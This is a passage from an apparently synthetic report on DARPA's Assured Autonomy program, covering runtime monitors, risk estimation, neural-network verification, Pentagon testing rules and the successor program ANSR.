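The monitor can also raise an alarm when the vehicle is not in danger. In another experiment, lines painted on the road were meant to mislead a self-driving car. The monitor detected the lines in all 105 episodes, but only 69 ended in a crash. Cai and Koutsoukos left open how to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones.

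Vanderbilt applied this kind of monitor to the undersea vehicle. Slides by Karsai and colleagues show the monitor's output when the vehicle loses sight of the pipe, and Koutsoukos's slides, *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, include an undersea vehicle among the evaluations. Neither set gives the monitor's error rates on the undersea vehicle.

### ReSonAte's estimates of risk

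Another Vanderbilt tool, ReSonAte (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021), estimates how likely an accident is under current conditions. It is based on the bow-tie diagram, which is standard in safety engineering. The diagram shows how a threat can lead to a loss of control and then to an accident, and which safeguards, called barriers, could stop it along the way.

For an undersea vehicle, they defined the threat as an obstacle closer than 30 meters and the loss of control as an obstacle closer than 5 meters. The accident was a collision. With one barrier on each side of the loss of control, the expected collision rate is

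λ = (rate of threats) × (chance that barrier 1 fails) × (chance that barrier 2 fails)

and the chance of at least one collision in time t is 1 − e^(−λt).

If the vehicle meets two obstacles per minute and the barriers fail 5 and 50 percent of the time, λ is 0.05 collisions per minute, which means a 5 percent chance of a collision in the next minute. If a damaged thruster raises the first barrier's failure rate to 30 percent, that chance rises to 26 percent.

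ReSonAte estimates these failure rates from simulations run beforehand. If a barrier failed in k of n simulations with a certain fault, the rate is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so 8 failures in 30 runs give a rate of 28 percent. During operation, ReSonAte looks up the rates that match the current weather, known faults and monitor readings. *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022), a later paper from the group, describes the same procedure.

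Hartsell and colleagues tested ReSonAte mainly on a simulated car in a city. Over 608 runs, the car averaged 0.83 collisions per minute. ReSonAte's changing estimates fit the observed collisions better than a constant rate of 0.83 did, even though the researchers had calculated that rate from the same collisions. ReSonAte's estimates tended to be too high when they exceeded one collision per minute.

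A vehicle good enough for service would crash far less often, so random simulations might produce too few failures to learn from. Hartsell and colleagues suggested steering the simulations toward dangerous conditions.

The formula also assumes that the barriers fail independently, which can make the estimated risk too low. For example, a weak thruster could make it harder both to avoid an obstacle early and to escape it at the last moment.

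The risk calculation took only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supplied its inputs lengthened each cycle of the car's software from 24 milliseconds to 217. The monitors therefore used almost 90 percent of the cycle time on a desktop computer with four graphics processors. Neema's target for monitoring overhead in the first phase had been 50 percent.

### A simulated stand-in for the undersea vehicle

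For their undersea test, Hartsell and colleagues used a simulated BlueROV2, a small, commercially available underwater robot. Another Vanderbilt University project page, *Assurance-based Learning-Enabled CPS*, says the researchers built the software for it on existing simulators during the program. The robot had to follow a pipeline and avoid obstacles such as rocks. One of its neural networks checked for signs of a failing thruster.

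The researchers used 350 simulations to estimate the failure rates. In the run they describe, one of the six thrusters dropped to 60 percent efficiency after 45 seconds, and the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25. The software then adjusted how it used the thrusters, and the estimate fell to 0.15.

The estimate moved in the right direction, but a single run can't show whether 0.25 was accurate. To check that, the researchers would have to repeat the situation many times and count the collisions. In 2021 they said they were still validating the estimates on more simulations.

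The assurance case can also use ReSonAte's estimates. If the risk exceeds a set limit, the claim that it is acceptable no longer holds, and the vehicle can surface. Other researchers later used the BlueROV2 assurance case as test material in *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024).

### Combining confidence in a proof's assumptions

The University of Pennsylvania's team studied whether a vehicle can check, while running, that a proof about it still applies. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, they used a simulated undersea vehicle from one of the program's challenge problems. The vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 meters from a pipeline, the range in which its side-looking sonar works. A small neural network set its turns every two seconds.

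The researchers first verified the network together with a simplified model of the vehicle, which had eight state variables. The proof applied only if the vehicle's distance from the pipe and its heading were among those for which verification had succeeded, and if the vehicle and its sensors behaved as the model predicted. A separate monitor estimated the probability that each assumption held.

The researchers tried several ways to combine the two probabilities. If the monitors give 90 and 80 percent, for example, and the assumptions are independent, the probability that both hold is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. A simple average gives 85 percent, which is too high because two assumptions can't both hold more often than the less likely one does. Squaring the product gives a more cautious 52 percent. The researchers also tried logistic regression and a Bayesian method, which learn from past data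 how to combine the readings.

They tested these methods in 194 runs of a detailed simulator that Northrop Grumman helped develop. The vehicle started 12 to 22 meters from the pipe, heading toward it, and had to turn sharply to stay at least 10 meters away. In about a third of the runs, a fin jammed and limited how fast the vehicle could turn. The monitors had to predict whether the vehicle would stay in the safe range for the next 30 seconds.

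| Method | Ranking score | Average error in confidence | Largest overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor of distance and heading alone | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Monitor of the model alone | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Weighted average | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Product | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Product squared | 0.82 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Bayesian method | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

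The ranking score is the chance that a method gives a higher confidence to a randomly chosen safe moment than to a randomly chosen unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For predictions grouped by confidence, the last column shows the largest amount by which any group's confidence exceeded its actual rate of safety. A negative value means the method was too cautious in every group.

The product had a only slightly better ranking score than the best single monitor, but it was much less overconfident. Squaring the product removed the overconfidence but caused it to underrate many safe situations. The Bayesian method had by far the best ranking score, though it needs data in which both monitors run together. The researchers split the data randomly in half for tuning and testing. If moments from the same run ended up in both halves, the Bayesian method's score is too high.

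When at least one assumption failed, the vehicle stayed safe only 6 percent of the time, so a broken assumption was a good warning of unsafe behavior. This matters because a proof can rest on assumptions so narrow that breaking them means little.

### Estimating risk without a proof

Pennsylvania's researchers also tried a statistical alternative. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) ran a simple model of the undersea vehicle many times and recorded how close it came to breaking its requirement in each run. They used these margins to calculate a measure of risk, such as the average margin in the worst few percent of runs. This shows how bad the rare failures are, unlike an average over all runs.

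Cleaveland and colleagues also wanted to know how much the risk could increase on a different system. Suppose the vehicle in the model always stays at least 3 meters inside its limits. If the real vehicle's path never differs from the modeled path by more than 1 meter, the real vehicle must stay at least 2 meters inside them. They generalized this reasoning to measures of risk. For complicated systems, they had to use data to estimate the difference between the paths, so the result holds only with a certain confidence.

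This approach can handle larger systems than closed-loop proofs because it only requires running the system. For the undersea vehicle, however, the "real" system in the comparison was a more detailed simulator, so the comparison did not measure how that simulator differed from real conditions at sea.

### Proofs about networks that ran on vehicles

The Pennsylvania group's work with Verisig on the lidar-guided racing car is the clearest case of a closed-loop proof covering a network on a physical vehicle. That car was not one of the program's three main testbeds.

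The evidence for the undersea vehicle is less direct. Karsai and colleagues applied Vanderbilt's verification methods to a network for Northrop Grumman's vehicle, combined with a model of the vehicle's motion. The network takes a few numbers about the pipe and nearby obstacles and sets the speed and heading. They proved only that the vehicle would not hit an obstacle during a single control step, and they do not say whether this version of the network ever ran at sea. The proof also leaves out a second network, which extracts those numbers from sonar images, so it does not rule out a collision if that network misses an obstacle.

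The Pennsylvania proof for pipeline following covers a longer period, but the network ran only in simulation. The researchers do not name the tool they used, but it was probably a version of Verisig.

Vanderbilt also developed a way to protect a vehicle without analyzing its network. Before the vehicle carries out a command, a program calculates every position the command could take it to in the next few moments. If the vehicle would touch an obstacle at any of those positions, a simpler controller takes over. This method, a form of runtime assurance, works for a network of any size because it checks only the command.

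Karsai and colleagues tried this on the same type of racing car. A large network steered the car from camera images at 1 meter per second, while the backup controller drove at 0.7 meters per second and steered toward gaps between obstacles. The car had collisions without the check and none with it. Over 20 runs with each of two kinds of controller, the check added about 7 to 20 milliseconds of running time on a small onboard computer. The guarantee still depends on an accurate model of the car's motion and on knowing where the obstacles are.

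HRL's verified lidar software ran on a full-sized military vehicle, the MRZR. HRL used its own toolkit, rather than NNV or Verisig, to prove properties of how the software labels lidar points. DARPA does not report any proof that the vehicle as a whole would avoid a collision.

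## What reached military acquisition and testing rules

HRL's verified lidar software ran on a vehicle that US troops use, but as an experiment rather than a purchase. A method changes how the military buys and tests systems only if officials require it, accept its results as evidence, or use it on a system under development. Public rules show which methods officials require and what evidence they accept. Public documents often don't list the tools that a contractor uses on a particular weapon.

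### What officials planned

After the first round of vehicle tests, DARPA reported in January 2020 that the technologies needed important further work before they would be "eligible for real-world deployment". It named the test partners but did not name any military program that intended to adopt the tools.

A year later, Neema presented Assured Autonomy on a panel about testing AI for military use. Greg Zacharias, another panelist, was chief scientist of the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), which reviews how major weapons perform under realistic conditions. His slides, in ARLIS's *Should You Rely on That AI?* (2021), show that the office had begun to receive test plans with "partial autonomy" in some components. The office was working on interim guidelines for them. Zacharias complained of a lack of test methods, tools and experienced people, and described existing certification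 methods as mostly manual and subjective.

The test office therefore needed the kind of help the program was meant to provide. Zacharias recommended simulation, automated testing, new statistical methods and instruments that record how a system reaches its decisions, but he did not list formal proof. He also warned that real-time safety monitors would themselves need testing. Neema's slides matched research teams to methods and test vehicles, but included no acquisition program and no date for handing tools to government testers.

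According to *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, the program released its toolbox through CPS-VO, an online platform for researchers who study computer-controlled physical systems. It also planned to release the toolbox through the platform of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's main office for adopting AI.

It is unclear whether the JAIC release took place. In 2022, around the time the program was due to end, the Pentagon merged the JAIC into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The merger may have disrupted the plan, or the tools may have moved to the new office without an announcement.

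The test office's May 2022 notice repeated DARPA's broader hope that companies would build the program's tools into design products for commercial and defense customers. It described no plan for the test office to use the tools itself.

### The documents that govern testing

Directive 3000.09 sets the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). This section discusses the version in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023).

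The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out more detailed procedures for operational testing, in which testers judge whether a system works under realistic conditions. Like the directive, the manual is binding, although the test office can approve exceptions.

Two Department of Defense guidebooks from 2025 offer advice on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still working on a system. They are the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (the AI guidebook) and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (the autonomy guidebook).

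| Document | Status | Formal verification of networks | Runtime monitoring | Assurance cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, January 2023 | binding | policy requires "rigorous" verification but names no method | indirect: AI must be "governable" | policy does not name them |
| Manual 5000.101, December 2024 | binding | absent | monitoring plan required | absent |
| AI guidebook, February 2025 | advice | described as a supplement to testing | described as useful | recommended in a similar form, the "assurance package" |
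| Autonomy guidebook, September 2025 | advice | proofs about systems in general accepted as evidence | recommended | recommended |

The binding documents also leave out much of what the program studied. The directive does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapons. The program's vehicles taxied, drove around obstacles and followed a pipe, and none of these tasks involved a weapon.

The manual covers more kinds of systems but excludes those trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) until test procedures for it mature. Boeing's collision-avoidance network and the controllers for Pennsylvania's racing car were trained this way, so the manual would not apply to similar networks on a military vehicle, though it would apply to a network like TaxiNet, which was trained on labeled images.

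### Formal verification

The directive's policy requires "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation". In engineering, verification means checking by any suitable method that a system meets its specification, so ordinary testing can satisfy the requirement without mathematical proof.

The 2023 revision also softened the requirement, according to Scharre (2023) of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The older text required these measures to "ensure" how a weapon behaves, while the new text requires them to "provide sufficient confidence". The new wording is more realistic, since no test or proof can ensure what a weapon will do in battle. But it gives developers less reason to seek a proof, because statistical evidence can also provide confidence.

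The Department of Defense's summary of the directive lists the condition that a weapon has demonstrated appropriate performance "under realistic conditions". A proof about a modeled vehicle could support the case for a weapon but could not meet this condition on its own.

The manual is much more specific, and it does not mention formal verification. Its examples of advanced methods are differential testing, which compares the outputs of similar programs; combinatorial testing, which tries combinations of inputs; and fuzz testing, which feeds a system random and unexpected inputs. All three run the system on selected inputs. The manual's measures of model quality, such as accuracy, also come from samples.

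Testers must also keep a separate set of test data that the developers never see, including examples unlike the training data. This set can cover a wide variety of scenes, which no verifier can do, but it cannot rule out errors in the worst case, such as when an enemy has slightly altered an image to cause one. A verifier can sometimes prove that no small alteration of a given image will cause an error.

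The manual allows such evidence. It lists robustness against adversarial inputs among the qualities to measure, and testers must justify their conclusions about performance across the "full space" of operating conditions. They must also help shape contracts that give them access to the developer's models, including the trained parameters. This requirement may be the manual's most useful provision for formal verification, because NNV, Verisig and Marabou need a network's weights to analyze it.

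The Department of Defense's AI guidebook is the most favorable to proofs about networks. In it, the department writes that formal methods, where they apply, give more confidence than empirical testing can. The guidebook describes three ways to prove properties of a network: constraint solving, which Reluplex uses; mixed-integer programming, an optimization method that can treat each ReLU as an on-off choice; and global optimization.

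But the guidebook's account of the field was already out of date in February 2025. Its section on formal methods names only one neural network verifier, Neurify, which succeeded Columbia's ReluVal and verified a network with 10,000 neurons in 2018. The section also discusses Pulina and Tacchella's work from 2010 but none of the program's tools. By 2026, several tools in the verification competition could solve most of the problems on VGG16, a far larger network. Those problems concerned small changes to individual images, so the guidebook's general caution about scale is still reasonable.

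It also identifies two practical obstacles. First, test teams need to be familiar with formal methods to review a developer's proofs, and to produce their own they need expertise as well as permission and means to install the tools. Second, a network has no behavior to analyze until someone has trained it, whereas engineers can apply formal methods to ordinary software from the specification onward. A late change to the training data can therefore make a proof obsolete just before a test.

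The autonomy guidebook has a section on formal verification of autonomous systems in general. It says proofs can be part of the evidence for a system's safety, but warns that they are expensive, hard to scale and sometimes unsuitable for complex interactions with the physical world. For tools, it refers readers to the website of High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), an earlier DARPA program that used proofs to protect conventional vehicle software from hackers.

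Assured Autonomy appears in a different section, on testing AI models, where the program's website is one of three recommended resources. This link is direct evidence that the program reached official guidance, but it is oddly placed. A tester who looks up formal verification will find an earlier program on code written by people, but no reference to Assured Autonomy, which tried to extend proof to trained networks.

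The slides for a 2025 webinar on testing AI from CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information center, recommend formal verification of machine-learning models, but the tools shown are general ones such as SPIN, Coq and Isabelle. SPIN explores the states of a system one by one, which works well for communication protocols but not for the vast number of possible inputs to a neural network.

One explanation for these gaps is that nobody had worked out who should use the new methods, or when. In *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) credit Assured Autonomy with advancing formal methods and runtime monitoring, but argue that the remaining gaps will stay unclear until the community works together to fit such methods into systems engineering. Wigness works at the Army Research Laboratory, so this criticism comes partly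 from inside the military.

Ellis and colleagues assign formal methods to the development stage, before formal acquisition testing begins. On that view, a contractor would run NNV while designing a network, and government testers would at most review the result. This division of work could explain why a manual for operational testers omits proofs. It also means contractors have little reason to produce proofs unless a contract or another rule requires them.

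### Runtime monitoring

The rules are much firmer on monitoring. The Department of Defense manual requires every test strategy to include a plan to detect changes in a system's design or environment that may call for more testing. Test organizations must also enable "timely detection of data drift", a change in the system's inputs over time. They must support monitoring after the system enters service, for example with automatic alerts or a way to return to a safer mode.

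The manual requires monitoring but not runtime assurance, in which software takes control from the network. Vanderbilt's detector of unfamiliar images could help to meet the drift requirement, but so could many simpler methods. The detector reacted in about a second, and Collins's monitors had to stop an aircraft before it left the runway, whereas a monitoring plan might rely on a monthly review of errors. Such a review could reveal that a network has become less accurate since the weather changed, but it would not prevent a crash.

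The directive is even less specific. It requires weapons that use AI to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which is that a system must be "governable". The manual defines this as being able to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. A developer could try to meet part of this requirement with a human operator and an off switch.

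The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook recommends runtime assurance, which it describes as a "wrapper" of predictable software around the autonomous system, with authority to intervene and bring the vehicle to a safe state. Collins used a similar design for taxiing. The guidebook emphasizes safety during tests, because a reliable safety layer lets a team try riskier behavior without losing the vehicle. It also lists drawbacks: monitors use computing power, they must be verified themselves, and the boundary between safe and unsafe states can be very hard to define.

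The guidebook does not credit this advice to Assured Autonomy. The two resources it recommends on runtime assurance, a 2015 paper on safe testing and a 2017 description of the monitoring tool R2U2, both appeared before the program's first contracts. DARPA's teams may have strengthened the case for runtime assurance by showing that it could work with neural networks, but test engineers already knew about the idea.

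The AI guidebook gives another reason to keep monitoring equipment on a system after delivery, which is that retraining always changes a network's performance by an amount nobody can reliably predict. To save weight and power, engineers often remove diagnostic instruments before a system enters service, so keeping them would require a decision early in the design.

### Assurance cases

The autonomy guidebook recommends assurance cases as a way to organize all the evidence about a system, though neither the manual nor the directive's policy statement mentions them. The guidebook also advises engineers to record "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be wrong. If a proof supports the claim that a network steers an aircraft toward the centerline, a defeater might be that the proof covers only images without shadows.

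The guidebook's recommended tools include AdvoCATE, from NASA's Ames Research Center, which Denney and colleagues had used in their work on dynamic assurance cases. This is the clearest example in these documents of software from the program's work, but AdvoCATE was several years older than Assured Autonomy. The guidebook recommends it for recording and managing ordinary assurance cases, which engineers revise as they develop a system. It does not describe dynamic cases, which a computer re-evaluates during a mission.

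The guidebook also warns that overall confidence in an assurance case is difficult to calculate. The SGT and Pennsylvania teams had worked on ways to calculate confidence while a vehicle is operating, but the guidebook's section on assurance cases does not mention their work.

In the AI guidebook, an "assurance package" is a collection of arguments that a system is trustworthy enough for its intended use. Its contents depend on whose trust the developer needs and how serious a failure would be, so a network that sorts maintenance records needs less evidence than one that steers a truck.

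But it also leaves a developer unsure how much weight a proof would carry. According to the guidebook, no published procedures or standards yet existed for the verification, validation and accreditation of machine-learning models, which is how the military accepts a model as fit for a particular use. Without a standard, one reviewer could accept a Marabou proof as strong evidence while another ignored it, and the developer would have to pay for the proof without knowing which would happen.

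The manual requires some of the material for an assurance case. Testers must collect evidence, develop a rationale for the system's performance and seek access to the contractor's safety documents. But the manual does not require anyone to combine these into a single argument that shows which claims depend on which evidence. If engineers retrain a network, testers know they need new tests, but they may not be able to tell which earlier conclusions are now unsupported.

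### Rules and offices in flux

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline was September 3. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has since issued one.

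A yearly review could help formal verification by giving officials regular opportunities to add a method to the directive once it becomes practical. More than ten years passed between the directive's first version and its 2023 revision, while verifiers improved greatly within five years. Officials could just as easily use the reviews to weaken the testing requirements.

Policy has been moving toward fewer restrictions on how the military uses AI. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The order covers how the military may use a model, not how testers should evaluate it. The military still needs to know when a model will fail, and arguably more so if it uses the model more freely.

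The Pentagon is also changing who manages autonomous systems. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reports that Hegseth created a portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. In October Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. A memo two months later set deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

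These changes could encourage or discourage verification. A manager responsible for many unmanned systems could require the same kind of evidence from every supplier, which would give companies a reason to invest in proofs. But if the main goal is to deliver systems quickly, verification methods that need rare expertise and days of computing will be easy to drop.

### Whether any weapon program used the tools

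DARPA's and the contractors' accounts of the vehicle tests mention no acquisition program that adopted NNV, Verisig, Marabou or a later version of any of them. Marabou did analyze Boeing's collision-avoidance network, but Boeing built that network for DARPA's research, not for an aircraft the military was buying.

This is weak evidence that no weapon program has used the tools. Companies often keep their design methods secret, and detailed test plans for weapons are rarely public. The manual also applies to programs under special access controls, which are among the military's most secret. Because Marabou is free to download, an engineer could use it on one component without DARPA or Marabou's developers finding out.

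Several programs could easily have used one of the tools without any public mention. As a hypothetical example, if ten programs had used one and each had an independent 10 percent chance of being mentioned publicly, the chance that none would be mentioned is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent.

Occasional use of proofs about neural networks during design is plausible, but widespread use is much less likely. The binding rules do not require such proofs, and the guidebooks list cost and expertise among the obstacles. A company that had satisfied a military customer with one would also have a commercial reason to advertise it.

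The manual is public, and it does not require formal verification. Secret programs might use NNV anyway, but they would be going beyond what the manual requires.

### Whether adoption is a fair test

The program probably failed to carry over into military testing. DARPA had planned to release the toolbox on a Pentagon platform, but it is unclear whether it did. Formal verification, which was central to the program, does not appear in the manual that the test office issued in December 2024, more than two years after the program's planned end. The office almost certainly knew about the work, since it had published a notice about the program in 2022 and its chief scientist had appeared on a panel with Neema.

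Defenders of the program can reply that DARPA exists to take risks. In 2022, DARPA's director told a Senate committee that the agency's programs aimed to transform defense, but added, "Please remember: some of these may fail." If officials judged every program by its effect on the rules a few years later, managers would have a reason to choose safe projects with obvious customers.

Leaving formal verification out of the manual may also have been sensible, because the tools were not ready. Nobody has proved that TaxiNet keeps an aircraft on a real runway, even though three well-funded teams worked on it. A 2024 rule requiring such a proof would have blocked useful systems or encouraged developers to prove something trivial.

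Guidance can also lag research by years. HACMS began in 2012, and the autonomy guidebook recommended it as a resource on formal verification 13 years later. By that standard, it is too early to expect much influence on guidance from Assured Autonomy, whose main work ended around 2022.

Adoption still matters, even though these are good reasons not to demand a binding rule. The argument that basic research needs no immediate use applies better to the Air Force and Navy grants that supported some of the same researchers than to Assured Autonomy. DARPA gave the program an end date, numerical targets and military test vehicles, and planned to put the results on a Pentagon platform, so it is fair to ask whether government testers ever received tools they could use.

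A trial could have answered that question without a rule change. Government testers, working without the researchers, could have tried NNV or Marabou on a network from a system the military was preparing to buy. They would have learned whether the contractor would hand over the weights, whether they could write a property that mattered to the system's users, and whether the tool could prove it before the test date.

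## Other routes out of the program

Research results can also spread through later programs, commercial software and civil aviation rules. Many groups were working on the same problems, so it is easy to give Assured Autonomy too much credit for later work. The strongest evidence of a link is a contract from the program. Without one, the same people may have continued their work or reused their code with other funding, and some later work shares only an idea with the program.

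### ANSR, the successor program

In June 2022, around the time Assured Autonomy was due to end, DARPA asked for proposals for a program called Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR). DARPA credits Neema with conceiving both programs. DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) lists Vanderbilt, Berkeley and Collins Aerospace, which had all worked on Assured Autonomy, among the new program's teams. Vanderbilt's ANSR contract also helped pay for NNV3, which included some code from Assured Autonomy.

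In its 2022 call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)*, DARPA credited Assured Autonomy with tools that explore a system's behavior through proof and simulation, monitors with ways to recover from faults, and a framework for assurance cases. It then described two problems that these results had not solved.

One route out of the program led to work on repairing neural networks. The program's tools helped engineers find defects faster, but the only remedy was to retrain the network, which might not remove the defect or help in new situations. TaxiNet, for example, had performed worse overall after Berkeley's researchers retrained it with more images of the runway crossing.

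The other problem was that a safe vehicle might not finish its job. Under runtime assurance, a network that copes badly with new conditions will trigger the fallback often. If a route has 20 stretches and the monitor has an independent 5 percent chance of stopping the vehicle on each, the vehicle has about a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) of completing the route without a stop. A commander could not rely on that vehicle, even if every stop were justified.

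Assured Autonomy had mostly tried to verify and monitor what ordinary networks do. DARPA's ANSR program instead changes the learned components themselves, combining networks with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules, maps, equations or short programs. In one possible training method, a computer adjusts the network's weights as usual, then searches for a combination of known rules or equations that reproduces the same data. It uses the result to guide the next round of training and repeats the process until the symbolic part stops changing.

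A learned rule in the form of a short program is much easier to verify than a network, because a tool can follow each of its branches. DARPA cited a 2020 study in which a system learned such programs from data and did not crash in an unfamiliar environment. But a vehicle still needs a network to interpret its camera images, and a verified rule for avoiding walls has no effect if the network fails to detect a wall.

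DARPA expected that teams usually could not analyze everything a system might do, so it asked them to identify an "assured region", where the system provably meets its specification, and to estimate the risk outside it. This is more realistic than Neema's original goal of guaranteeing safety in adversarial environments.

### A drone that scouts a city

ANSR's main task is a reconnaissance flight over a dense city. A soldier marks an area on a map, and the drone has to choose its own path, identify people and vehicles, work out which are hostile, and build a shared picture of the situation for troops. DARPA also wanted the drone to carry an "effects payload", a military term that can mean a weapon or a device such as a jammer, with a person supervising its use. This makes the task much closer to combat than taxiing or following a pipe.

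| | Assured Autonomy | ANSR |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | prove and monitor what trained networks do | combine networks with explicit rules |
| Planned phases | 18, 15 and 15 months | 18, 15 and 15 months |
| Separate team to attack safety claims | none in the plan | Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory |
| Planned final test | demonstration on the program's vehicles | live exercise at a military site |

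ANSR's evaluator is an improvement on Assured Autonomy, where researchers produced much of the evidence about their own tools. DARPA wanted the evaluator to act as a red team, which looks for ways to make a system fail. It would change the scene, for example by altering how people and vehicles move, and measure how much worse the system performed. The target was a performance loss of less than 5 percent.

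DARPA also set a target of a tenfold improvement over existing systems, which is harder to interpret. It estimated that existing object recognition was about 60 percent accurate with a moderate amount of training data. Accuracy can't rise tenfold from there, so for recognition the target makes sense only if it refers to the error rate, which would have to fall from about 40 percent to about 4 percent.

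*Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (Keno, Pioch and colleagues, 2024) describes the simulator that Microsoft and the research company STR built for the program. For the first evaluation, the simulator generated more than 9,000 variations of search missions in a suburban neighborhood, with different flight paths, weather and camera noise.

The simulator also supplies information that a camera can't. A drone might be sent to find a red sedan with a garage to its right, and it receives the probability that the car is in each part of the search area. Suppose it sees two identical red sedans, one in a part with a probability of 60 percent and the other in a part with 10 percent. If one of them must be the target and nothing else distinguishes them, the chance that it is the first is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 86 percent. A network trained only to recognize cars would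 provide no basis for choosing between them.

In this first evaluation, the teams could develop the software that planned the flight separately from the software that interpreted images. The planning software received perfect information about the target once the drone had it in view, and the image software followed paths certain to pass the target. This makes development easier, but such tests can't show what happens when a recognition error sends the drone the wrong way. Keno and colleagues planned to join the two later, move to a denser city and prepare for live tests. They also planned to create scenes with Scenic, the Berkeley language that researchers had used to find TaxiNet's failures.

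The published results so far come from simulation. *NEUSIS* (2024), for example, describes a search system that uses neural networks to recognize objects and a symbolic model to track where the target might be. The system outperformed a baseline on missions from the program's simulator.

DARPA does not appear to have published any results from the live exercise. It told bidders to assume a January 2023 start for budgeting, so the last phase would run until about January 2027 and the exercise may not have happened yet. But funding is falling. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) lists budgets of $9.6 million for fiscal 2023, $14 million for 2024, $19 million for 2025 and $4 million for 2026. It attributes the drop partly to a change in how DARPA groups its programs and partly to ANSR likely nearing completion.

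DARPA has since started CLARA, a program that Grosof (2026) describes in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* as a search for new foundations for systems that learn and reason with high assurance. Its only evident link to Assured Autonomy is their similar aim.

### From networks to the programs around them

Gabor Karsai leads Vanderbilt's part of ANSR, with Xenofon Koutsoukos as co-leader. Both had worked on the undersea vehicle's toolchain. According to Vanderbilt University's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, the new project includes methods for combining evidence into assurance arguments and updating risk estimates during a mission. These continue the university's earlier work on assurance cases and ReSonAte. Karsai and Taylor Johnson are also developing a testing framework and a small autonomous drone in another DARPA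 project, Vanderbilt's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS) - DAINS*.

NNV's developers have also moved beyond single networks. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for behavior trees, which robots use to decide what to do next. A simple tree for a drone might check the battery, fly home if it is low, and otherwise continue an inspection. The robot runs through the tree repeatedly, and each run is called a tick. Some steps can be neural networks.

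BehaVerify translates the tree, its surroundings and a requirement into a form that an existing program, nuXmv, can check exhaustively. If the requirement can fail, nuXmv returns a sequence of events that breaks it. Modeling each step within a tick separately would make this slow, so BehaVerify treats a whole tick as one change of state. In the developers' simple drone example, two ticks take two changes of state instead of 15.

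When Serbinowska and colleagues recreated another group's drone example, they found a previously unreported fault: it could violate a battery-priority requirement. Every model in the paper uses variables with a finite number of values, such as positions on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. A real drone moves continuously, so a proof on the grid covers its decisions but not its exact flight path. The paper is connected to Assured Autonomy through its coauthors, who include Johnson and several other NNV developers.

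### Verification in commercial software

DARPA had hoped that companies would build the program's tools into products for engineers. One company, MathWorks, added neural network verification to MATLAB, which many engineers use to design control systems. An engineer gives the AI Verification Library a network, a lower and upper limit for each input, and the expected answer. The library tries to prove that the network gives that answer for every input within those limits.

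MathWorks' *AI Verification Library for Deep Learning Toolbox* dates this function to the company's second release of 2022. Later versions added support for networks with branches and a way to detect inputs unlike the training data. The library's page showed about 3,100 downloads after an update in October 2025. This count is some evidence of interest, but it does not show how many engineers used the library on a real product.

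In 2026 the company added an interface to α,β-CROWN, the competition's winner, for networks in two common formats. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to use the interface on the collision-avoidance networks that Reluplex first analyzed in 2017. The addition probably provides what Tumlin and colleagues found missing when they tried the 2025 version on these networks.

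None of the library's known methods comes from Assured Autonomy. α,β-CROWN came from outside the program's teams, and DeepPoly, which the library uses for image classifiers, came from ETH Zurich. MathWorks has contact with the program's researchers through NNV and the competition, which uses the same format for properties as the MathWorks example. However, MathWorks and the program share no contract or code, so the idea is the only documented link between them.

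Verification has therefore reached engineers much as DARPA wanted, but the tools use algorithms developed outside the program. This is good for engineers, though it is weak evidence that the program succeeded.

### The program's own website

The public tools portal is the route most directly linked to the program, which created it. *Continual Assurance of Learning-Enabled, Cyber-Physical Systems (LE-CPS)* (Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, 2021) describes a site where users could find tools by category, run them in a web browser, and read or watch documentation, videos and examples. The site ran on CPS-VO, a platform for researchers. Running the tools in a browser would have saved engineers from installing several interdependent research programs.

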